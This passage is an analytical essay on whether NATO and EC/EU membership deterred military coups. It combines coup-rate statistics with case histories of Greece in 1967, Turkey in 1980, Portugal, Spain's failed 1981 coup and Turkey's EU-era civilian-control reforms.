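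Some of NATO's member-years were under dictatorship. Excluding every year that began under an unelected government removes 28 years for Portugal, seven for Greece and four for Turkey, which leaves NATO with 1,437 democratic member-years. It removes none from the EC/EU. Recent years in Turkey and Hungary still count as democratic, although some indices no longer class either country as a democracy. The 39 excluded years contain two successful coups, a rate of about 5 per cent a year. One of them, in Portugal, opened the way to democracy.

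| Group | Democratic country-years | Successful coups | Rate per year | 95% upper bound if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NATO members | 1,437 | 4 | 0.28% | – |
| Greece and Turkey in NATO | 137 | 4 | 2.9% | – |
| Other NATO members | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | 0.23% |
| EC/EU members | 1,051 | 0 | 0 | 0.29% |
| Eight democracies outside NATO | 602 | 0 | 0 | 0.50% |
| Five neutrals while outside both NATO and the EC/EU | 233 | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |

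Greece and Turkey account for 148 member-years, including their years of military rule, or a tenth of the NATO total. Five of the six successful coups inside the alliance happened there, including all four against elected or civilian governments. Elsewhere in NATO, no democracy has lost its government to a coup in 1,300 member-years, excluding France in 1958.

That second figure is limited evidence, because excluding Greece and Turkey for having had coups guarantees a clean record for the rest. Excluding them is reasonable only if the criterion could have been applied before the coups, such as their relative poverty when they joined NATO in 1952. Portugal was poor too, but it was a dictatorship until 1974 and had become considerably richer by the time it was a democracy.

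The risk of a coup can be above zero even where none has happened. If the chance of a coup is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a yearly risk above 3/n would produce no coups in n years less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 1,300 years in the other NATO democracies, the upper bound is 3/1,300, or 0.23 per cent a year. If France in 1958 counts as a coup, the estimated rate there is 1 in 1,300, or 0.08 per cent, and the upper bound rises to about 0.36 per cent. In the EC/EU the estimate would be 1 in 1,051, or roughly 0.1 per cent.

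These bounds are too optimistic because the years are not independent. Norway had the same army, the same parties and nearly the same income in 1975 as in 1974, so the absence of a coup in the second year adds very little evidence. In the extreme case, each country either is or is not a place where a coup will succeed within the period, and this never changes. The thirty NATO members other than Greece and Turkey then supply thirty observations instead of 1,300. At the same 95 per cent level, thirty countries without a successful coup are compatible with up to about 10 per cent of such countries being vulnerable. The right bound lies somewhere between the two calculations, because countries do change over seventy years, but slowly.

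Coups tend to recur in the same countries. The LSE student project *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that a coup in the previous five years was associated with a predicted coup risk about 10 percentage points higher. Turkey's three successful coups all came from the same army, which saw itself as the guardian of the state, so they are not three independent tests of whether NATO membership prevents coups.

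### Democracies outside the alliance

Sweden, Finland, Switzerland, Austria, Ireland, Japan, Australia and New Zealand had no successful coups in 602 country-years outside NATO. If NATO membership kept democracies free of coups, these comparable democracies should have had some. The count starts in 1949, or when occupation ended for Austria (1955) and Japan (1952), and stops for Finland and Sweden when they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. The closest thing to an attempt was probably in Tokyo in 1970, when the novelist Yukio Mishima and members of his private militia took a general hostage and urged the garrison's soldiers to revolt, but they jeered at him. This would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because Mishima held no position in the state.

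Not all of these countries had always been safe. Young officers in Japan killed several leading politicians in a coup attempt in 1936, Finland put down a far-right rebellion in 1932, and Austria's chancellor shut down parliament in 1933. They were not all rich at the start either. Japan was poorer in 1952 than Greece was in 1967, which suggests that income alone does not explain the pattern. The LSE students also found that growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors. Military influence in government was the strongest, more than six times as important as the next variable. Japan had dissolved its old army in 1945 and kept the new one under tight civilian control.

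Still, the comparison has little statistical power. If the eight outsiders had faced the average rate of all NATO democracies, 0.28 per cent a year, they would have had an expected 1.7 successful coups in 602 years and a 19 per cent chance of having none. If their true risk had been 0.4 per cent a year, four times that of an otherwise identical member at 0.1 per cent, they would still have had about a 9 per cent chance of having none. So the figures are consistent with membership making no difference to rich democracies, but also with membership greatly reducing a risk that was already small. They do rule out that rich democracies outside NATO were nearly as exposed as Greece and Turkey were inside it, because at that rate the eight would have had about eighteen coups.

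Defenders of the outside-support explanation can reply that the neutrals benefited from American power too. This is clearly true of Japan, Australia and New Zealand, three of the eight, which were not neutral and signed security treaties with the United States in 1951. Japan also had American troops and a constitution that American officials had drafted. Austria spent ten years under Allied occupation and received Marshall aid. Sweden planned in secret for Western help in a war, and Switzerland had NATO members on most of its borders. All eight traded in a world economy that the United States had done much to build.

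The reply is weaker for the five neutrals, though, because they lacked several possible protections against coups. Their officers had no careers in NATO's command to lose. The countries had no foreign garrisons on their soil, except Austria before 1955 and Finland, where the Soviet Union kept a base until 1956. No ally had promised to defend them, so none could threaten to withdraw the promise. During the 233 country-years when they were also outside the EC/EU, a junta would have had no membership there to lose either. Whatever protected them must have been domestic or as general as peace and trade in Western Europe, to which American power may well have contributed.

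Finland is the hardest case for the reply. It turned down Marshall aid under Soviet pressure and in 1948 signed a treaty of friendship and assistance with Moscow. Washington had less influence there than anywhere else in democratic Europe. The Soviet Union may have deterred Finnish officers, since an anti-communist coup could have brought in the Soviet army. That would still be deterrence from outside, but it would not have come from NATO or the United States.

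American protection did little to prevent coups in poorer allies, which the reply also has to explain. Thailand has been a US treaty ally since the Manila treaty of 1954, and *Cases of Democratic Breakdown* lists coups against its elected governments in 1976 and 1991. The army overthrew two more, in 2006 and 2014. Twenty-one of the 54 breakdowns on the same list, including four in Argentina, took place in Latin American countries that had signed the Rio Treaty of 1947, which contains a promise of mutual defence like NATO's. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Countries Having Experienced at Least one Coup d'État*, which covers a wide range of American client states, shows the same divide, with coups in Greece, Honduras, Pakistan and Peru but none in Norway, the Netherlands, Japan or New Zealand. The Rio and Manila treaties had no standing command like NATO's and no common market attached, so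 they test NATO's effect less well than a closer equivalent would. But the coups in Argentina and Thailand show that an American promise of defence was not enough to keep an army from seizing power.

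## What did the allies do about the coups in Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1980?

Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952. Both relied on American weapons and had officers who thought they were entitled to overrule politicians. If outside support protects elected governments, the allies should have tried to prevent the coups of 1967 and 1980, or at least punished the officers responsible afterwards.

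### What Washington knew about the Greek plotters

Greece was due to hold an election on 28 May 1967. George Papandreou's Center Union party had won 53 per cent of the vote in 1964, but he had resigned as prime minister in 1965 after a quarrel with King Constantine over control of the army. A CIA poll predicted that he would win by a larger margin this time. American diplomats disliked this prospect, mainly because of his son Andreas, who said that Greece had lost its sovereignty to NATO. As early as September 1965, Norbert Anschuetz, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, advised avoiding George Papandreou's return to power if possible.

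The political scientist Klarevas (2004), in *Were the Eagle and the Phoenix Birds of a Feather*, concludes from declassified American records that this hostility did not lead Washington to sponsor a coup. The embassy did propose a covert operation, costing $200,000 to $300,000, to help moderate candidates in a few swing districts. It did so partly to avert a right-wing coup, which Ambassador Phillips Talbot feared if Andreas did well. "What we don't need in NATO now is a Greek military dictatorship," Talbot wrote in February 1967. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the proposal because he thought the security risks outweighed the political gain.

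The Americans knew that a coup was possible. From June 1965 the CIA filed 15 reports on a group of officers called the Revolutionary Council, which included Lieutenant Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos, who later led the junta. In December 1966 the agency reported that the group had discussed the political situation but had not decided to set up a dictatorship. It filed nothing on the group in the two months before the coup. By then most of the rumours were about a different plot, in which generals loyal to the King would act in May. On 29 March the King told Talbot that he could not risk letting Andreas come to power.

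American officials warned the palace several times against unconstitutional measures, but did not tell the King what the United States would do if he took them. In January John Maury, the CIA station chief, told the head of the King's office that Washington's reaction would be "extremely unfavorable". But after Talbot spoke with the King and asked for instructions, the State Department told him to say that the American reaction would depend on circumstances. Talbot added that dictatorships were wrong in principle and rarely worked.

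The colonels may not have heard even that warning. The embassy had told its staff to avoid sources who might know about a coup, because asking questions could look like sympathy. Maury later thought this was why the Americans missed the colonels' plot. As a result, they were warning the King and his circle while the colonels prepared to act. On 14 April Talbot asked Washington for urgent advice. The reply came within hours of the coup on 21 April and proposed a compromise between the King and George Papandreou.

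Suspicion of the CIA has lasted because Papadopoulos had reportedly been the liaison officer between it and the Greek intelligence service. Robert Keeley, an embassy officer who later wrote a memoir of these years, said the embassy had no biographical data on the colonels, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's 15 reports on their group. He also thought that junior American intelligence staff who sympathised with the colonels might have known about the plot and kept quiet. Klarevas argues that an administration that refused to meddle in a few election districts would not have sponsored a coup. This is persuasive about Rusk and the White House, but less so about individual officers in Athens. When the State Department released many of the records in 2002, the Greek media concluded that Washington had known of possible coups and been indifferent, according to the U.S. State Department's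 *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* (2002).

### The emergency plan

The Greek colonels probably seized Athens using a modified version of a plan called Prometheus. Maury described it as a NATO contingency plan for the military to take control during a war or revolution. Andreas Papandreou alleged that American colonels had revised the plan shortly before the coup so that the Greek army could use it without a foreign attack. He admitted that nobody had proved this allegation, and Klarevas found no evidence for it.

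If Maury was right, the alliance gave the Greek army a reason to have such a plan. NATO would then be partly responsible for the means of the coup, though not for the decision to stage it. The same is true of the tanks, which were American.

### Washington's first reaction and the partial embargo

Before dawn on 21 April, the King told the American defence attaché to get word to Washington "and have them send your army in", but the United States sent no troops. At midday Talbot reported, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* (1967), that a small army group had acted without the high command but the service chiefs had since joined it. He saw no resistance. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, suggested that the United States should at some point express regret, "even if softly".

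Talbot was firmer in private. He told the junta's civilian prime minister that Washington was deeply distressed, partly by the use of American equipment, and made sure the new rulers noticed a task force of the US Sixth Fleet in Greek waters. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece*, Rusk hoped the King would bargain with the officers, but left him to decide whether to resist or give in. On 24 April the department suspended military aid. At a NATO meeting soon afterwards, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Greek deputy prime minister that it would be extraordinarily hard to continue the programme unchanged without a timetable for returning to constitutional rule.

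The suspension covered only tanks, aircraft and other heavy equipment, while some spare parts and ordnance kept arriving. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the National Security Council Review Group Meeting* from the autumn of 1969, the United States had delivered equipment worth $100 million in grants and $47 million in surplus stocks, and was withholding $52.6 million, about a quarter of the total. Washington had released some of the suspended items after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Stuart Rockwell of the State Department told the meeting that the pressure "had not been particularly effective".

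Henry Kissinger, who chaired the meeting as President Nixon's national security adviser, said that the United States gave military aid to countries because they were important, not to support their governments. He had been "horror-stricken" to learn that Greece was the only possible staging site in the Mediterranean for a Middle East crisis. The group considered releasing the weapons in stages as the junta restored constitutional government. When Kissinger asked what would happen if the Greeks did not cooperate, Rockwell saw no reason why the United States could not release the weapons anyway.

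If the colonels guessed this, they had no reason to make concessions. But a firmer threat might have failed too, because officers who expect to go to prison if they lose power will not give it up for $52.6 million worth of equipment. Frank Shakespeare, the head of the US Information Agency, observed that the Americans were in effect asking the regime to bring itself down.

Nixon sent a new ambassador, Henry Tasca, who reported that the junta would stay in power for the immediate future and that the embargo was undermining Greek security. According to the U.S. State Department's summary of the records, Nixon decided to lift the embargo on the understanding that Tasca would use this concession to press for reform and eventual elections. G. Warren Nutter at the Pentagon complained that scarce aid money was being spent on storing and maintaining the withheld equipment.

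In July 1970 Secretary of State William Rogers suggested that the Greeks could lift martial law and set a date for municipal elections in return for resumed arms shipments. His message, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece* (1970), treats the decision to resume shipments as already made. Washington announced the end of the embargo in September. In December 1971 Lord Brockway complained in the House of Lords that Greece had been under martial law for four and a half years, according to Hansard (1971). The Americans kept their bases throughout, and the junta later let Sixth Fleet ships use Athens as a home port.

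### The European response to the colonels

Greece had more to lose from the European Economic Community. Their association agreement, in force since 1962, was meant to lead to full Greek membership within 22 years. The European Parliament (1967) condemned the coup and called for the agreement to be suspended until democracy returned. The Community stopped new loans and talks on aligning farm policy, but continued to cut tariffs as the agreement required. This became known in French as *le gel* (the freeze), and Haritos (1979) examined its economic and political effects in *Le gel de l'accord d'Athènes*.

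The Community had been milder with Turkey after the coup of 1960. According to Akıncılar Köseoğlu's *A Comparative Analysis on the EU's Reactions to Military Interventions*, the Community froze talks on a Turkish association agreement, resumed them in July 1962 and signed the agreement in September 1963. But the Turkish officers had allowed an election in 1961, so the difference may be due more to how the two juntas acted than to favouritism.

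The freeze worried Greek business. The Federation of Greek Industries wanted the country back on the path to membership and supported freer trade to repair relations. This partly fits Pevehouse's argument about business elites. But the federation did not campaign for democracy. In 1973 it backed Papadopoulos's plan for elections under the regime's control, because it wanted a stable government that Europe would accept.

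The Council of Europe went further. In September 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought cases against Greece before the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints under the European Convention. After taking evidence for about two years, including from torture victims, the Commission found that no emergency had justified suspending Greeks' rights and that the police routinely tortured political prisoners. On 7 December 1969 the Greek government declared the report "null and void". Five days later, with a vote on its suspension imminent, it announced that it was leaving the Council and renouncing the Convention. The ministers' resolution of April 1970, reproduced in the CVCE archive, gives both dates. Lord Chalfont, a British minister, called the outcome inevitable (Hansard, 1969).

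The junta lost no weapons and hardly any money by leaving the Council. But it could no longer dismiss the accounts of torture as communist propaganda, because a body that Greece had helped to set up had examined the evidence and confirmed them.

### Why NATO did so little

Denmark tried to put the Greek coup on NATO's agenda in the spring of 1967. The allies settled the matter among themselves and made no public comment. *A discordant Note* (Pedaliu, 2011) reports that every member except Portugal was revolted by the regime, but the alliance was reluctant to put effective pressure on it. The paper also describes how two successive secretaries-general, Manlio Brosio and Joseph Luns, worked to contain the dispute and keep Cold War priorities first.

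Some of the larger allies also wanted to do business with Athens. France stayed on cordial terms with the junta and developed trade with Greece, according to Catsiapis. British officials pursued a possible order for railway cars, according to Declassified UK. The foreign secretary, George Brown, argued that public condemnation would have left Britain unable to speak its mind directly to the colonels. In 1971 a later government told the House of Lords that it was not for Britain to tell the Greeks how to run their internal affairs.

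The most persistent critic was Max van der Stoel, who had documented the junta's abuses for the Council of Europe and became Dutch foreign minister in 1973. Before his first NATO Council meeting, the American ambassador in The Hague told him that such pressure belonged in the European Community's admission process, not in a military alliance. Van der Stoel raised the matter anyway at the meeting in June 1973. Without naming a country, he said that the allies could hardly press the Soviet bloc on human rights if they did not all practise what they preached. Six colleagues supported him, and Luns told reporters that ministers had discussed members' failure to respect the treaty's democratic principles. But the communiqué did not mention Greece, and van der Stoel himself approved a sale of munitions to the Greek air force.

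The allies that criticized Greece had no legal procedure for removing it from NATO. Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave after giving a year's notice, but no article lets the others suspend or expel one. The allies make decisions by consensus, so the accused government can block them. The general law of treaties allows the other parties to unanimously suspend or end a treaty with a state that commits a material breach. But they would have to argue that a coup is such a breach, and the treaty's only commitments to democracy are its preamble and a general promise to strengthen free institutions.

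Person and McFaul want the allies to amend the treaty to let them suspend or even remove members that fail basic democratic standards. This might help, but only if the major allies were willing to use the power. In 1969 American officials feared that merely asking NATO to review military aid to Greece would cause "an awful row". Van der Stoel did not want Greece expelled because he thought this would help nobody, least of all the regime's victims.

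### What ended the Greek dictatorship

Divisions within the military weakened the Greek junta before it fell. Part of the navy mutinied in May 1973. Papadopoulos then promised elections, but in November his soldiers crushed a student uprising in Athens. Hardliners led by the military police chief, Dimitrios Ioannides, then removed him. In July 1974 they backed a coup against President Makarios of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. The Greek army mobilised in chaos, and within days its senior commanders asked civilian politicians to take over.

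The Cyprus crisis explains the timing of the junta's fall far better than sanctions do. When the junta fell, the partial American embargo had been over for nearly four years and the European freeze had lasted seven. Sanctions may have helped indirectly. Papadopoulos promised elections, possibly in part because he wanted to repair relations with Europe, and that promise split the junta. But the split first led to harsher rule. The freeze probably mattered more after 1974, when Greek politicians could offer voters a return to Europe.

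Greece's new democratic government withdrew the country from NATO's military structure because the alliance had failed to prevent the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the period. In 1999 President Clinton told an audience in Athens that the United States had let its Cold War interests prevail over its obligation to support democracy.

### Turkey before 1980

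Washington accepted Turkey's first two coups easily. The officers behind the 1960 coup pledged loyalty to NATO in their first broadcast, and the United States recognised their government within days. In an oral history collected by ADST, an association that interviews retired American diplomats, Daniel Newberry recalled a report from before the coup about officers openly discussing a plot against Adnan Menderes's government.

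Turkey's 1971 coup by memorandum caused even less trouble with its allies. The Nixon administration mainly wanted Turkey to stop growing opium, and within months the army-backed government agreed to ban the crop. Officers could see that a change of government by force need not damage relations with the United States, though the opium ban doesn't show that Washington wanted the coup.

Congress punished an elected Turkish government for invading Cyprus far more severely than any American administration punished Turkish officers for a coup. In February 1975 it banned arms deliveries to Turkey. The embargo lasted more than three years, though Congress eased it after some months. According to *Turkey and US Security Between NATO and the Islamic World* (2023), the Turks responded by halting activity at most of the 26 American-staffed bases.

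The episode also showed Washington that sanctions against Turkey could harm US interests. By 1980 the United States had lost its ally in Iran, and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, so Turkish bases had become more valuable to it.

### The coup of September 1980

Political violence killed more than 600 people in Turkey in July and August 1980, and parliament had failed to elect a president in over 110 ballots. On 12 September General Kenan Evren and the other commanders seized power. Nobody organised resistance, and many Turks welcomed the coup as the only alternative to anarchy, according to Country Studies.

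The Americans had expected something like the 1980 coup in Turkey. Their embassy warned in March 1977 that the army might intervene at any moment, and a CIA report of December 1978 also raised the possibility. The generals publicly warned the politicians in early 1980. On the day of the coup, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1980) noted that Evren had apparently met his commanders beforehand on the pretext of discussing NATO exercises. It added that almost all the new leaders had trained in the United States, valued NATO membership and would be looking for "a measure of understanding".

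After the September 1980 coup in Turkey, the United States did not penalize the plotters and tried to soften other countries' response. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey*, sent later that month, explains the policy. The first American statement, issued within hours, expressed concern about the seizure of power from an elected government but promised that aid would continue. The department immediately sent the statement to the capitals of NATO and other industrial countries, and believed that this had muted criticism in some of them. American diplomats also worked to save a NATO exercise in Turkey.

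In the telegram, the department asked for a timetable for restoring democracy, the release of politicians who faced no criminal charge, flexibility over Cyprus and help in bringing Greece back into NATO's military structure. It said these steps would make it easier to win support in Congress. But it said security cooperation would probably continue unchanged, so the generals risked little by moving slowly.

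President Carter then wrote privately to Evren in early October, in a second *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey*. He sympathized with the difficulties that had led to the takeover and thanked Evren for promising to restore democracy, but his only specific request concerned Greece. Carter thought the draft's ending was "very weak and uncertain" but approved it. Greece rejoined the military structure later that month after Evren dropped Turkey's objections.

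US military aid to Turkey rose under Ronald Reagan, who spoke of returning relations to what they had been in the 1950s. MERIP's *Turkey and US Strategy in the Age of Glasnost* (1989) contrasts this support with the damage the coup and repression did to Turkey's relations with Europe.

### Did Washington approve the coup in advance?

Many Turks believe that the United States gave permission for the 1980 coup. They often cite a remark that the journalist Mehmet Ali Birand attributed to Paul Henze, a former CIA officer on Carter's staff, that "our boys" had done it. Henze later denied saying this. Even if he said it, the remark would show that he was pleased and knew the generals, but not that the United States had given them permission.

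According to the Kurdish Peace Institute's *The Ankara Method*, Henze later said that Carter's officials would not have tried to talk the generals out of Turkey's 1980 coup had they known of it, but would have preferred not to be told. Ambassador James Spain's cables, described in Daily Sabah's *No need for panic, we know military leaders well* (2018), were similarly relaxed. In one, he wrote, "We know all of the military leaders quite well," and predicted no change in Turkish foreign policy.

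None of this shows that Washington ordered the 1980 coup or approved it in advance. The generals had their own reasons to act, and their predecessors had carried out coups in 1960 and 1971 without American help. The CIA's first reports read as if its analysts were still trying to understand what had just happened. It's more likely that the Americans expected a coup, did little to discourage it and were relieved when it came. But this makes little difference to deterrence, because officers who are confident that their main ally will accept a coup don't need to ask it first.

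### European pressure and the return to elections

European governments were divided at first. On 13 September the CIA reported that a European Commissioner had said Turkey could not join the Community without restoring democracy, and that West German officials were worried about their parliament's reaction. Two days later it reported that Belgium had withdrawn from the NATO exercise, but that nine other allies seemed likely to go ahead. On 17 September it reported that most governments publicly regretted the takeover but sympathised with the generals' aims. In *The Generals Take Command in Turkey* (1980), the CIA predicted that most NATO and Community members would support the regime if it avoided widespread abuse and moved gradually towards democracy.

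After the 1980 coup, Turkey's generals detained hundreds of thousands of people, and reports of torture multiplied. The European Community held back an aid package of 600 million ECU, its unit of account, and suspended the association agreement in 1982, according to Akıncılar Köseoğlu. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly stopped seating Turkish members. In July 1982, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden brought a human rights case against Turkey like the one against Greece. But the Council never suspended Turkey, and the five governments settled the case in 1985 in return for promises that included ending martial law.

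Turkey held an election in November 1983. The generals allowed only three parties to run and had already given Evren a seven-year term as president, but voters rejected the party they favoured. European pressure may have influenced the date, since Evren announced a timetable at the end of 1981 after months of complaints. But he had promised on the first day of the coup to restore civilian rule, and the officers who took power in 1960 had also held elections, after only seventeen months. The generals of 1980 faced more foreign pressure and stayed in power twice as long. Europe's main effect was probably to make indefinite military rule less attractive to officers who did not want it anyway, and it did not stop them from writing the rules for the civilian politics that followed.

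### The failed coup of 2016

In July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The American government called on all parties to support the elected government while the fighting was still going on. This statement was much clearer than anything the US had said in 1967 or 1980, but it probably contributed little to the coup's failure, since crowds, police and loyal troops defeated the plotters.

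Erdoğan then detained as many as 50,000 people and purged the courts, the police and the universities. He also recalled many Turkish officers from NATO posts. Secretary of State John Kerry warned that the alliance would watch Turkey's conduct, but no penalty followed. Erdoğan complained that the West had shown him too little solidarity and went to meet Vladimir Putin. The political scientists Michael Poznansky and Keith Carter argue in *NATO members are supposed to be democratic. What happens when Turkey isn't?* (Good Authority, 2016) that the lack of a penalty was consistent with the alliance's history. NATO had never removed Portugal or Turkey, though both had fallen far short of democratic standards before.

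### Coups that may never have been attempted

The Greek and Turkish cases show that NATO membership is not enough to stop a politically active army from seizing power. They also suggest that the threat of punishment was weak because Greece and Turkey were valuable to the alliance and their officers were anti-communists who could promise to keep the bases open. The European institutions penalized the coups more heavily because they had rules about democracy, could withhold aid or membership, and depended less on Greek and Turkish bases than the United States did.

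A defender of NATO can reply that these coups are cases where deterrence failed, and that a list of coups leaves out the plots officers abandoned. Even if membership had halved the risk in Greece and Turkey, some coups would still have occurred.

The reply is sound, but it needs evidence that officers gave up plots for this reason. The closest example here is the Greek King, who heard repeated American warnings and had not launched his generals' coup when the colonels acted. But he might have hesitated for other reasons, and he might still have gone ahead in May. In Turkey the generals warned the politicians for months before they struck, and according to the available American records, they delayed because of Turkish politics. After the coups of 1960 and 1971, they had little reason to fear Washington's reaction.

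## Did joining the EC or EU keep armies out of politics, and what did it fail to prevent?

The European Community's freeze did not remove the Greek colonels, but the Community had more influence over governments that wanted to join it. Greece, Portugal and Spain all applied within three years of the end of their dictatorships, and all three had officers who were used to running the government or influencing it. No army has overthrown a government in any of the three since they joined. The Community's contribution is hard to measure because much of what kept their armies out of politics happened before they joined.

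### How conditionality works

The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, allowed any European state to apply and did not mention democracy. In practice only democracies could join. In January 1962 Willi Birkelbach, a German Social Democrat, argued in a report to the Community's parliamentary assembly that members had to guarantee democratic practices and fundamental rights. A few weeks later Franco's Spain asked for talks on association, with membership as the eventual aim. It got only a trade agreement, in 1970.

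EU leaders wrote the rule down in Copenhagen in June 1993, when former communist countries were preparing to apply. The Copenhagen criteria require a candidate to have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a working market economy and the ability to carry out the duties of membership. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on each candidate every year. Negotiations cover more than thirty subjects, and any member state can block progress on any of them. In 1997 the Commission judged that only Slovakia, of ten post-communist applicants, failed the political test. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, lost power after an election the next year, and membership talks began in 2000.

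For existing members, the EU's main instrument is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. Four-fifths of the governments can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values, if the European Parliament consents. All the other governments must agree to declare that a serious and persistent breach exists before they can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, and they cannot expel it.

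A candidate has to satisfy every member government, but a existing member can escape punishment if just one other government protects it. Suppose that 26 governments decide independently, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of protecting a member that has taken over its courts. The chance that all 26 agree to punish it is 0.95²⁶, or about 26 per cent. If the country were still a candidate, and each government had a 5 per cent chance of vetoing its entry over the courts, the chance of at least one veto would be 74 per cent. Real governments watch each other before deciding, so these figures are a poor guide to the real odds, but the rules do favour whoever benefits from inaction. A member also already has the market access and subsidies that a candidate hopes to gain.

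The EU might respond to an open coup faster than Article 7 suggests, because other governments would have little to dispute if soldiers occupied a parliament. If the country used the euro, the European Central Bank (ECB) could also stop supporting its banks. In June 2015, the ECB's cap on emergency lending forced Greek banks to close within days, in a dispute unrelated to democracy. No coup attempt in a euro country has tested this.

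### Greece and Portugal after 1974

Konstantinos Karamanlis, the conservative who became Greek prime minister when the junta fell, applied for full EC membership in June 1975, presenting it as protection for the new democracy. The Commission thought the Greek economy was not ready and proposed a waiting period. The member governments overruled the Commission within weeks, largely for political reasons, and Greece joined in January 1981.

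The hardest test came that October, when Andreas Papandreou's Socialists won an election. The prospect of Papandreou in government had led both the King's generals and the colonels to plot coups in 1967, but in 1981 the army did nothing. Papandreou had campaigned against the Community, but once in office he kept Greece in and bargained for more money for its farmers and poorer regions. This is what we would expect if membership reassures conservatives by limiting what a left-wing government can do.

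But Greek officers had other reasons to stay out of politics. They had watched the junta lead the country into disaster in Cyprus. Its leaders were serving life sentences, and the army now had Turkey to worry about. Karamanlis had also legalised the Communist party and retired officers close to the junta well before the EC agreed to admit Greece. The EC probably did more to make the change of government in 1981 uneventful than to secure democracy in 1974 and 1975, when it was in most danger.

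Portugal's officers had ended the dictatorship in April 1974, and many of them did not want to hand power to the parties. After a failed right-wing coup in March 1975, radical officers nationalised the banks and set up a Council of the Revolution. But voters did not back them in the April 1975 election for an assembly to write a constitution. Mário Soares's Socialists won 38 per cent and the Communists about 12.

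In July 1975 the Community's leaders announced that they could support only a pluralist democracy in Portugal. They approved emergency loans in October, as moderates were regaining control of the government. German Social Democrats had been helping Soares's party with money and advice since before the revolution. This case is better evidence than most because outsiders made their offer while the outcome was still open. Still, most voters already supported the moderates, and Portuguese commandos under António Ramalho Eanes defeated the radical paratroopers who rebelled in November.

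Officers then kept a formal political role for seven more years. Portugal applied to join the Community in March 1977, while the officers on its Council of the Revolution could still block laws as unconstitutional. The parties abolished the council in 1982, and Portugal joined in 1986. The Community would probably not have admitted a country whose officers could veto its laws, but the main Portuguese parties wanted to abolish the council anyway.

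### Spain's failed coup of 1981

Spain belonged to neither NATO nor the Community when officers attempted a coup on 23 February 1981. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into parliament and took the deputies hostage as they voted on whether to make Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. A third plotter, General Alfonso Armada, hoped to head a government of national salvation.

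The plotters needed other commanders to believe that King Juan Carlos supported them. This was plausible because Armada had been the King's secretary. The commander of the armoured division outside Madrid telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. When he learned that Armada was not there and was not expected, he concluded that the King was not behind the coup. The King and his staff spent the evening calling the regional commanders, several of whom were waiting to see who would win. Shortly after one in the morning, the King appeared on television in uniform and condemned the coup. Tejero surrendered around noon.

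The King succeeded partly because many of these officers had served Franco loyally, and Franco had told them to obey his successor. Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region and kept most of its troops in barracks, reportedly said later that he would have stormed parliament if the King had ordered it. His loyalty to the King, which was decisive that night, did not come from any commitment to Europe or even to democracy.

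While the deputies were still hostages, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, called the coup attempt an internal Spanish matter. President Reagan telephoned the King to express support after it had failed. An officer still deciding whether to join would have concluded from Haig's statement that Washington might accept either result. Yet the United States had bases in Spain and was the Spanish military's main arms supplier, and it could have threatened the plotters with damage to that relationship.

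The hope of joining the Community could have worked more slowly, by reducing civilian support for a coup. After Franco's death, nearly all the parties, employers and unions wanted to join, partly because membership would confirm that Spain had become a normal European democracy. Plotters could offer these groups only renewed isolation. No large party backed them, and Tejero rejected Armada's proposed cabinet because it included Socialists and Communists. But entry looked distant in February 1981. Spain had applied in 1977, and in 1980 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had called for a pause in enlargement. The plotters' main grievances were Basque terrorism and self-government for the regions, and the prospect of membership did not deter them.

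Calvo-Sotelo took Spain into NATO in May 1982, partly to give officers a task outside the country. Five months later the authorities uncovered a plan for another coup on 27 October, the day before an election that the Socialists were expected to win. The Socialists won, and the army accepted the result. Their defence minister, Narcís Serra, then put the service chiefs firmly under civilian authority and reduced the number of officers. Spain joined the Community in 1986, after most of these reforms. The prospect of entry made them easier to defend, but Spanish courts, ministers and loyal commanders had already dealt with the men most likely to attempt a coup.

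### Post-communist candidates and Turkey

Soldiers were less of a threat in the countries that left communism after 1989. Communist parties had kept their armies under close political control, and few officers had any tradition of ruling. The EU concentrated on courts, minorities and corruption, and largely left the issue of civilian control of the army to NATO. Poland still needed stronger civilian control. At a meal on a training ground in 1994, President Lech Wałęsa encouraged his generals to declare no confidence in the head of the civilian-led defence ministry, whom he soon dismissed. A law that took effect in 1996, when Poland badly wanted to join NATO, put the general staff under the ministry.

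None of the post-communist countries that joined the EU has had a successful coup since it applied. In Georgia and Azerbaijan, which had no comparable prospect of membership, armed men drove out elected presidents in 1992 and 1993. But both were at war and poorer than the countries that joined, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of EU candidacy.

Turkey is a better test because its army had removed governments before. The EU made Turkey a candidate in December 1999. Generals had long used the National Security Council, a body of senior ministers and commanders, to tell governments what to do. Between 2001 and 2004 Turkey gave civilians a majority on the council, made clear that the council's decisions were only advice, and opened its top administrative post to a civilian. Turkey also removed the army's representatives from the boards that supervised universities and broadcasting.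 Turkish governments openly linked these changes to EU membership, and membership talks began in 2005.

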